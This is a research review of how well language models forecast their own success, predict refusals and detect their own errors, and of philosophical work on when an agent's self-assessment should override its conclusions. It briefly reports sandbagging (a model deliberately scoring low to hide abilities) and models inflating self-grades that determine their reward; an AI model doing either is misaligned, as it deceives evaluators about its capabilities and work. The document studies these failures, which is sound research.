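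In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested how well models forecast their own success at tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal. On 100 such tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two models small enough to run on a consumer device, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. All three lowered their forecasts on a harder set of tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

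On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so their predictions seem to have reflected the task more than each model's own ability. But on another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. Models' predictions can therefore reflect their own limits, but not reliably.

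### Deciding which work to accept

To turn down work it can't do, an agent has to make a good forecast and then act on it. Barkan and colleagues tested this with their contracts, on each of which a model could win or lose a dollar. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts, covering every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Before each decision, it could see its earlier submissions, their results and its total profit.

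Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more as they gained experience. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts and made roughly no profit. Every model still predicted success more than half the time.

The models that improved had mainly become more selective about which contracts they accepted, and had hardly become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. A model with even a modest ability to rank contracts can benefit from accepting only the half it rates highest, but it makes no use of that ability if it accepts them all.

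Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were approximately rational given their inflated forecasts. For each amount of accumulated profit, they looked for a threshold probability p above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Such thresholds predicted nearly all of its decisions. At the threshold, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

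p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u(w) is the value the agent places on having w dollars. An agent that cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 50%. If its threshold were 70%, losing a dollar would matter 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much to it as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

This is weaker evidence of rationality than it may seem. Any threshold between 0% and 100% implies that the model prefers more money to less, so that part of the test was almost impossible to fail. The decisions of a model that accepts nearly everything would also fit a threshold. The models gave their forecast and their decision in the same reply, so the decision may simply have followed from the number they had just written. Even so, the decisions agreed closely with the forecasts, which suggests that bad decisions came mainly from bad forecasts.

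The contracts also tested self-knowledge less directly than the Python tasks. Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. To do well, a model only had to recognise which tasks are hard for language models in general. The other 676 tasks, which only some models solved, would have been a better test of whether a model knew its own limits.

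Overconfidence also makes it harder for a model to hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test. To reach a chosen score, the model must predict which questions it can answer. Barkan and colleagues expect an overconfident model to score far below its target, which evaluators could probably detect.

### Confidence during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues found that working on a task did not consistently improve models' forecasts of their own success. They had ten OpenAI and Claude models attempt 499 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked for a new forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing the tasks they solved from those they failed after submitting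 their work than after their first tool call. The Sonnet models got better at this at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, but they lost the improvement as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder repairs and had a separate agent, built on the same model, make the forecasts. One version of this agent could read the code before the repair but not run it, and another reviewed the finished repair.

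| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the repair | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models distinguished successful repairs from failed ones slightly less well when they saw the finished repair, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. One repair was supposed to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the forecasting agent gave it a 45% chance of success because the programmer would have to know an exact internal name. The reviewer thought the finished code looked sound and gave it 82%, but the repair failed.

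When Kaddour and colleagues told GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs before giving a forecast, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30. But its forecasts fell almost as much for good repairs (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points), and its AUROC did not improve. A simple statistical correction to the original forecasts reduced the calibration error to 0.01. An outsider can therefore make a model's forecasts well calibrated without the model getting better at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

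Agents that search the web judge their finished work well. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. At the end, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the models' word probabilities exceeded 0.60.

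Li and colleagues attribute the weak early forecasts to agents changing direction. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Over four searches, an agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different combinations of clues, approaches that it later abandoned. It then found the right man, and its confidence rose to 95%. Across all the tasks, confidence was only weakly related to success before an agent's last change of direction and more closely related afterwards.

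More information improves a forecast only if it helps show whether the work is correct. The web agents may have judged their finished work more accurately because they could check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, while the code reviewers could not run any tests.

### Choices in place of stated probabilities

When a model states a probability, it may be imitating the way people express confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) avoids this problem with a game adapted from studies of animals, which cannot report how sure they are. The model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions each, and the model learns how often the teammate is right. The model then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible. Ackerman separately tests which questions the model can answer. A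 model that can predict its own success should answer those questions itself and pass on the rest.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, measures this with a correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the model always chose correctly. The highest score was 0.32. With that score, a model that could answer half of the questions and delegated half would make the right choice 66% of the time.

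Even this ability may come partly from features of the question that anyone could see, such as its length. Ackerman tested 17 models and controlled for such features. The models' choices still reflected their own knowledge, but only weakly and not on every set of questions. Newer models generally did better. He acknowledges that other visible clues to difficulty may remain.

The game also separates a model's self-knowledge from its willingness to act. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. These models, like those that accepted every contract, could have useful information about their own knowledge and still gain little from it.

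In a second game, Ackerman told models that their previous answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could predict its own answer would always avoid repeating it. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 showed an ability to do this on both sets of questions that other strategies, such as answering more randomly, could not explain. GPT-4.1 had been weaker than GPT-4o at delegating, which suggests that knowing whether one can answer a question and knowing what one would answer are separate skills.

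### Foreseeing a refusal

Models predict their own refusals much better than their success at difficult tasks. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous, and then made the same requests in new conversations. Each request came in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour correctly in 95.7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 93.0%, GPT-5.2 in 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B in 80.0%. Llama distinguished the requests it would refuse from those it would answer about as well as the Claude models did, but it predicted refusal too often. Its predictions were correct for 98.9% of the requests it consistently refused, but only 68.7% of those it consistently answered.

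Accuracy fell for requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Sonnet 4.5 was right about 78% of the time on these requests, and GPT-5.2 between 66% and 69%. Some of this fall comes from the test's design, because anyone who makes the same prediction for all three wordings of such a request can be right at most two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 was close to this limit. Sonnet 4.5 exceeded it, so it must have predicted some of the effects of wording.

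These borderline requests resemble tasks close to an agent's limit, because even a correct prediction of refusal is unsafe if the model would also predict refusal for a paraphrase that it would answer. High confidence did not always separate these cases from the rest. Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time when it reported the highest confidence, but GPT-5.2 reported the highest confidence for 80% of its errors.

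Gondil did not compare the models with outside predictors. Another model might predict the same refusals by judging how harmful each request is, so the models' high accuracy does not show that they have privileged access to their own internal states.

### First-order and second-order error detection

Researchers can more easily study whether a model has its own source of information about its errors after it has given an answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations of confidence from neuroscience. In the first-order explanation, the signal that selects an answer also determines how confident the system is in it. For a language model, this signal is the probability of the words in its answer. A model that always chooses the most probable words would then have no basis for judging that its answer is wrong and another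 is better, although it could still register a low probability. In the second-order explanation, a partly independent process evaluates the finished answer, and its result can conflict with the signal that selected the answer. People have a similar experience when they cannot recall a name but recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to answer 7,227 trivia questions, recorded its confidence, and later showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. Among the wrong answers, word probabilities did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but its stated confidence did (0.74). A linear probe was much more accurate (0.96), using activations from the line break after the answer, before the model had read the instruction to check it. This supports the second-order explanation.

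These results concern whether the model would reject its answer. Stated confidence (0.74) was no better than word probabilities (0.76) at predicting whether the answer was right. The probe did contain some information about correctness that was missing from the model's outward signals. For 856 wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence and other outward signals were no better than chance.

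The signal also seems to affect the model's behavior. When the researchers erased the answer from the input, the model could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back about three-quarters of this ability. Removing only the activations at the line break had no effect, apparently because the last word of the answer carries the same information.

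Gemma approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. If we treat right answers as knowledge and approval as a claim to know, Gemma comes close to positive introspection (knowing what it knows) but falls far short of negative introspection (knowing what it doesn't know). Its approval is not very informative, because about 82% of the answers it approved were right, compared with about 76% of all its answers. Its rejections are rarer but more useful, since about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

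### Why a capability is not an inner state

The activations can contain a signal about an answer because the answer already exists. Whether a model can solve a task also depends on things outside it, such as its tools, the time it has, the number of attempts and the standard it must meet. The results that Suvarna and colleagues report for Qwen3.5-9B on the easier set of terminal tasks show how much this matters:

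| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 42.0% |
| 32 attempts, from which Qwen3.5-9B selects one | 54.2% |
| 32 attempts, from which GLM-5.2 selects one | 64.6% |
| 32 attempts, with success if any attempt works | 85.0% |

The same model makes the attempts in every row. If a user asks whether it can solve a task that it solves once in ten attempts, the correct answer depends on how many attempts it gets and who chooses among them.

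The answer also depends on how often the model has to succeed. GLM-5.2 solved one of the harder terminal tasks in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%. That is enough for a user who needs it to work four times out of five, but not nine times out of ten. If each attempt has an independent 81% chance, the model has about a one-in-eight chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The required success rate made no difference for the coding agent because it had a sharp limit of sixty minutes. But if an agent's success rate falls gradually from 80% on 20-minute tasks to 50% on 60-minute tasks, whether it can do a 40-minute task depends on the required rate.

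A forecast is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the conditions of the attempt. Khaitan and colleagues asked for conjectures that the model could resolve in one or two focused sessions, but the attempts continued for almost three weeks, with web searches and several copies of the model working in parallel. The model solved few problems even with this extra help, so its forecasts for one or two sessions were probably even more inflated than the figures suggest.

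These conditions also affect which cases count as similar when we ask whether an agent knows that it will succeed. If an agent may lose access to a tool or run out of time, the similar cases include the same task with fewer tools or less time. The agent has to be told by its developers what resources it will have, or find out for itself, because it cannot learn this by examining its activations.

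## When a system's self-assessment contradicts its answer

Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, argues that a system can know something even when its own evidence makes it almost certain that it doesn't know it. This goes further than denying the KK principle, which could fail even if a system that knows something always had fairly good grounds for thinking that it knows.

### Improbable knowing

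Williamson assigns probabilities to the possible situations behind the operator K. In his simplest models, all situations start out equally likely, and a system's evidence is everything it knows. The system can rule out any situation that conflicts with this evidence, and the probability of a claim on the evidence is the share of the remaining situations in which the claim is true.

The coding agent with a 52-minute task and a five-minute margin cannot rule out any of the eleven lengths from 47 to 57 minutes. It would succeed at all eleven, so the probability that it will succeed is 1. It would also know that it will succeed at the nine lengths up to 55 minutes, so the probability that it knows this is 9/11, or about 82%.

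The probability is much lower for the most precise thing the agent knows about the length, that the task takes between 47 and 57 minutes. The range shifts with the length of the task, so the agent would know this only if the task took exactly 52 minutes. The probability that it knows this is therefore 1/11, or about 9%. With a margin of h steps, the probability is 1/(2h + 1), so measuring lengths in seconds and keeping the five-minute margin would lower it to 1/601. The agent can even know that the probability is this low, since it is no higher at any other length.

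The problem is milder for a user who only wants to know whether the agent will succeed. If task lengths are evenly spread, then whenever the agent knows that it will succeed, the probability that it knows this is above one half. But if 99% of tasks between 50 and 60 minutes took more than 55 minutes, an agent with a 55-minute task would know that it will succeed, even though the probability that it knew this would be only 1%.

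The problem remains even if the agent is uncertain about the margin. Williamson argues that if the margin is as likely to be larger than its actual size as smaller, the probability that the agent knows the most precise range is still at most about one half. The problem also remains if the agent can read its own estimate exactly. In another of his models, errors have no upper limit, and an agent knows less when its estimate is worse. If the agent estimates 52 minutes and the task takes 52, it knows the length to within five minutes of its estimate. If the task takes 54, it knows the length only to within seven minutes of that estimate. Because the agent doesn't know how good its estimate is, it may know the narrower range without knowing that it does. The sensor model avoids this result by assuming a fixed limit on errors, which developers would find hard to guarantee for a language model.

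Improbable knowing makes it hard to act on knowledge. Suppose the agent's instructions allow it to rely on a statement only if it knows the statement is true. At 52 minutes, the agent is allowed to rely on the range from 47 to 57, but its evidence makes it 91% probable that it isn't allowed to. Williamson accepts this consequence and holds that an agent that held back would have a good excuse but no justification. By the same argument, he concludes that a belief can be rational even when the believer's evidence makes it almost certain that it isn't.

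### Evidence about one's own reasoning

In Williamson's examples, the agent reasons perfectly and lacks only precise information. In other cases, the evidence suggests that the reasoning itself went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines higher-order evidence as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. In its main example, Aisha is flying a small plane and correctly works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning without the pilot feeling any different. Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get them right only half the time.

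The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel there is. But if Aisha stays confident about the fuel while accepting that her confidence is probably unjustified, philosophers would call her state epistemic akrasia, which means believing p while also believing that your present evidence doesn't justify believing p. Philosophers disagree about which of the two beliefs, if either, Aisha should give up.

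Many hold that the warning defeats Aisha's belief about the fuel. If she could keep that belief, she could also argue that she must be immune to the altitude, since she reached the conclusion her instruments support. Sophie Horowitz points out that Aisha could repeat this over many flights and credit herself with a perfect record without independently checking her answers. To prevent such reasoning, defenders of defeat usually require her to set aside the calculation the warning calls into question. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects that the instruments may still entail that there is enough fuel, so Aisha could be rational only by breaking a rule of rationality. Adding exceptions to the rule does not help, because a further warning could cast doubt on the exceptions. In *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Conee replies that some theories of defeat escape Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument.

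Michael Titelbaum argues that Aisha should instead revise her judgement about herself. Suppose her evidence requires her to believe that she has enough fuel. If the same evidence could also make it rational to believe that this belief is irrational, she could rationally be akratic, meaning that she holds a belief she considers irrational. Titelbaum thinks this is impossible, and concludes that she cannot be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. Another argument is that a warning about one's reasoning is misleading if the reasoning was sound and superfluous if the original evidence already required a correction. But Aisha does not know which it is, and it would be reckless to take passengers across the Pacific on the assumption that the warning is misleading.

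A third group, the level-splitters, holds that Aisha can keep both beliefs. On their view, she uses all her evidence, basing her belief about the fuel on the instruments and her belief about her reasoning on the altitude. Improbable knowing supports this view, because it means the two levels can mismatch even when nobody has reasoned badly or received a misleading warning. Several philosophers who otherwise accept defeat allow akrasia in cases like Williamson's. To answer Horowitz's objection, level-splitters still have to explain why Aisha may not use her belief about the fuel to dismiss the warning.

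### Giving self-assessment a veto

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) applies this dispute to agents that check their own work. In its example, an agent examines a widely used software library and soundly infers that one of the library's functions lets attackers run commands it should block. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator identifies no particular error, and this time the warning is mistaken. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified, which Agolli calls its self-assessment, accepts the warning, but the agent still believes that the function is vulnerable.

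A developer could prevent this by giving the self-assessment a veto, so that the agent withdraws every conclusion it rejects. Agolli points out that a ban on akrasia does not by itself justify a veto, because an agent could also comply by dropping the negative judgement. The best defence he finds is the practical one that an agent that cannot tell which warnings are mistaken will do better by always deferring to a reliable evaluator than by never doing so.

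He takes this defence from Lasonen-Aarnio, although she is a level-splitter and her subject is human belief. Her *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat* describes Lobelia, who works through forensic cases in a mountain hut. Lobelia correctly identifies a culprit, but a doctor wrongly tells her that the altitude has impaired her reasoning. She keeps her belief, which may still be safe and may still be knowledge. Lasonen-Aarnio still criticises her for being disposed to ignore such warnings, because that disposition would lead her astray in more normal cases. She judges a disposition by comparing it with the best alternatives open to the believer. Keeping a belief only when the warning is mistaken would be better still, but she thinks people cannot normally do this, since they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

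The veto is justified only if this last point holds for artificial agents, and in a stronger form. An agent could do better than always deferring by recognising enough of the mistaken warnings, even if it missed some.

### Information contained, used and available

Agolli replies that an agent might be sensitive to an error that its self-assessment has missed. He distinguishes three relations between a system and information about its own reasoning:

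- The system contains the information if someone could recover it from the system's internal states.
- It uses the information if the information affects which conclusions the system reaches or keeps.
- The information is available to self-assessment if it affects the system's judgements about whether its conclusions are justified.

We tend to assume that people can draw on whatever sensitivity they have to their own errors when they assess themselves. This assumption fails for agents that Agolli calls dissociated. Such an agent uses an internal signal of whether its reasoning was sound when it decides whether to keep a challenged conclusion, but its self-assessment has access to neither that signal nor evidence of how reliable these decisions have been. In the two-operator account, the bridge from first-level to reflective knowledge has failed.

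Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that an evaluator has warned against. The warnings are right 90% of the time, so 900 conclusions rest on defective reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping a defective one and scores nothing for giving one up. Deferring to every warning scores 0, while keeping every conclusion scores 100 − 900 = −800.

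Now suppose the internal signal is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the defective ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound and 45 defective conclusions and scores 50. This is better than it would do by deferring, even though the warnings are usually right.

The self-assessment has no access to the signal, but it has some information of its own, such as the result of an imperfect check of the inference. It approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

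| Internal signal | Check | Sound | Defective | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The agent is akratic about the 101 conclusions in the second row. If its self-assessment acted as a veto, the agent would withdraw them all, and its score would fall from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but the veto would change the outcome only for these 101, which the agent would otherwise have kept, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of them.

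A self-assessment that rejected every answer would be right 900 times, so being right 920 times is only a small improvement. This supports Agolli's point that overall accuracy is a poor reason to grant a veto.

The negative judgements are still useful. Suppose that the agent also gains a point for each correct conclusion it reports and loses a point for each wrong one, and that for 0.2 points it can find out for certain whether a conclusion is correct before reporting it. Reporting all 140 kept conclusions unchecked would earn 50 points, and checking them all would earn 67. Checking only the 101 that its self-assessment rejected would earn 73.8. The agent therefore does best by keeping the rejected conclusions for its own further reasoning and having them checked before it reports them.

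### Training for agreement

Developers could instead reward an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, and let training determine which changes. Agolli objects that training could produce agreement by making either one worse. The agent could learn to drop sound conclusions, as under a veto, or it could learn to approve whatever conclusions it keeps, which he calls an echo.

The conflict alone does not show whether the answer or the self-assessment needs correcting. In another of his examples, an auditing agent concludes that a company has paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects this conclusion, but the agent keeps it. The agent should drop the conclusion, yet from the outside this conflict looks just like the one about the software library.

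Agolli illustrates this with two groups of 1,000 conclusions, each containing 100 sound ones. In both groups, the self-assessment rejects every conclusion, but the agent keeps 140 of them. The groups differ only in how many of those 140 are sound.

| Sound conclusions among the 140 kept | Agent's score without a veto | With a veto | Correct self-assessments before an echo | With an echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
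| 95 | 50 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| 45 | −50 | 0 | 900 | 850 |

In the first group, a veto harms the agent and an echo improves the self-assessment. In the second group, both effects are reversed. How often the agent and its self-assessment disagree is not enough to tell the groups apart.

None of the experiments Agolli cites trained a model for exactly this type of agreement, but some come close. Africa and Ting found that when a model's grades for its own work determined its reward, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy. Huang and others found that models asked to review their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

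Agolli proposes replacing the veto with a principle he calls Comparative Authority. When an agent's self-assessment rejects a conclusion, the agent should examine the conclusion further but need not withdraw it. Developers should let the self-assessment force a withdrawal only if they have evidence that this helps the agent tell sound reasoning from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. They should also give the self-assessment access to the internal signal, or to the record of the agent's past decisions, while keeping its independent checks.

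In the worked example, this access would end the akrasia. A self-assessment that had the signal would put the chance that a disputed conclusion is sound at 57/101, or 56%, and would approve the conclusion. The akrasia therefore has no value of its own in the example. It occurs because the self-assessment lacks information, and a veto would end it by discarding that information.

### Evidence of dissociation in current models

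Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown a current system to be dissociated, but separate experiments support parts of the idea. Orgad and others trained classifiers on models' activations and compared them with the models' own judgements of their answers. For one model and one set of questions, the classifier separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.74 for the model's own judgement, so the model contained information that its self-assessment did not fully reflect. Experiments on Gemma 3 12B by Kumaran and others suggest that models also use such information. The model tended to keep its answer despite contrary advice when the probability it had assigned to that answer was above a fairly sharp threshold, and readily changed its answer when the probability was lower.

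These findings concern whether answers are correct, while Agolli's argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. A model can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, or a false one by good reasoning from misleading information. No study has measured a signal of soundness that still guides a model after a credible warning but is unavailable to its self-assessment.

The trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues on the larger model Gemma 3 27B suggests the opposite of dissociation. The internal signal they found seemed to help produce the model's verdict on its own answer, so it was at least partly available to self-assessment. Gemma's decisions about whether to keep an answer also mostly followed the verdict. When it correctly rejected a wrong answer, it gave a different one 97% of the time. It also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had approved, so its revisions did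 not always follow its verdicts. But in these cases it abandoned an answer it had endorsed, whereas Agolli's agent keeps one it has rejected. The experiment asked for a second answer every time, which may have encouraged changes, and it included no outside warnings.

Agolli proposes a more direct test. Researchers would first alter the internal signal while holding the warning fixed, to see whether the agent's decision changes but its self-assessment does not. They would then vary the evaluator's record while holding the signal fixed, to see whether only the self-assessment changes. If both predictions held, the decision and the self-assessment would have separate grounds. Even then, a language model might only be answering two prompts differently, without literally believing the conclusion and judging it unjustified. Agolli replies that his advice to developers applies equally if the two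 conflicting processes are not beliefs.

### When deferring is still better

Agolli's result depends on a very good signal. With equal gains and losses, keeping conclusions on the strength of a signal beats deferring to every warning only if

Among conclusions with the signal, more are sound than defective when (share of sound conclusions with the signal) / (share of defective conclusions with the signal) > (number of defective conclusions) / (number of sound conclusions).

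In his example, the left side is 95%/5% = 19 and the right side is 900/100 = 9. Even a signal present for 80% of sound conclusions and only 10% of defective ones falls short, because its ratio is 8. The agent would keep 80 sound and 90 defective conclusions, so it would do better to defer. Deferring is also better than relying on the original signal if the evaluator's warnings are right 99% of the time, because the required ratio rises to 99.

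The same formula applies to Gemma's verdicts on its trivia answers, with correct answers in place of sound reasoning. About 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong, so keeping some of them would make sense only if Gemma had a signal that was more than five times as common among the rejected answers that were right as among those that were wrong. Nobody has shown that it has such a signal. Letting Gemma revise its answers in that experiment raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%, whereas the self-review that Huang and others studied did not raise accuracy.

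If the harm of keeping a defective conclusion is more than about 1.3 times the benefit of keeping a sound one, the veto becomes the better policy for the 101 disputed conclusions. But Agolli's scoring doesn't penalize giving up a sound conclusion. If withdrawing the report on the software library would leave a real vulnerability open to attackers, that harm counts against the veto.

Whatever impairs the reasoning may also impair the signal. Lack of oxygen could distort both Aisha's calculation and her sense that she calculated correctly, and the same misleading pattern that caused a language model's error may also raise its internal confidence. Agolli therefore requires that developers establish the signal's reliability without relying on the disputed conclusion, and that the warning not undermine the signal itself.

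Until developers have tested this for a particular agent, they have more reason to defer to a reliable warning than Comparative Authority suggests. The paper requires evidence before a warning can veto a conclusion, but in Agolli's example an agent without a useful signal loses 800 points by keeping everything. If an independent check is easy, the agent can keep its conclusion while it waits for the result. If it must act irreversibly before anyone can check, it should act as though the warning were right, unless not acting would be riskier.
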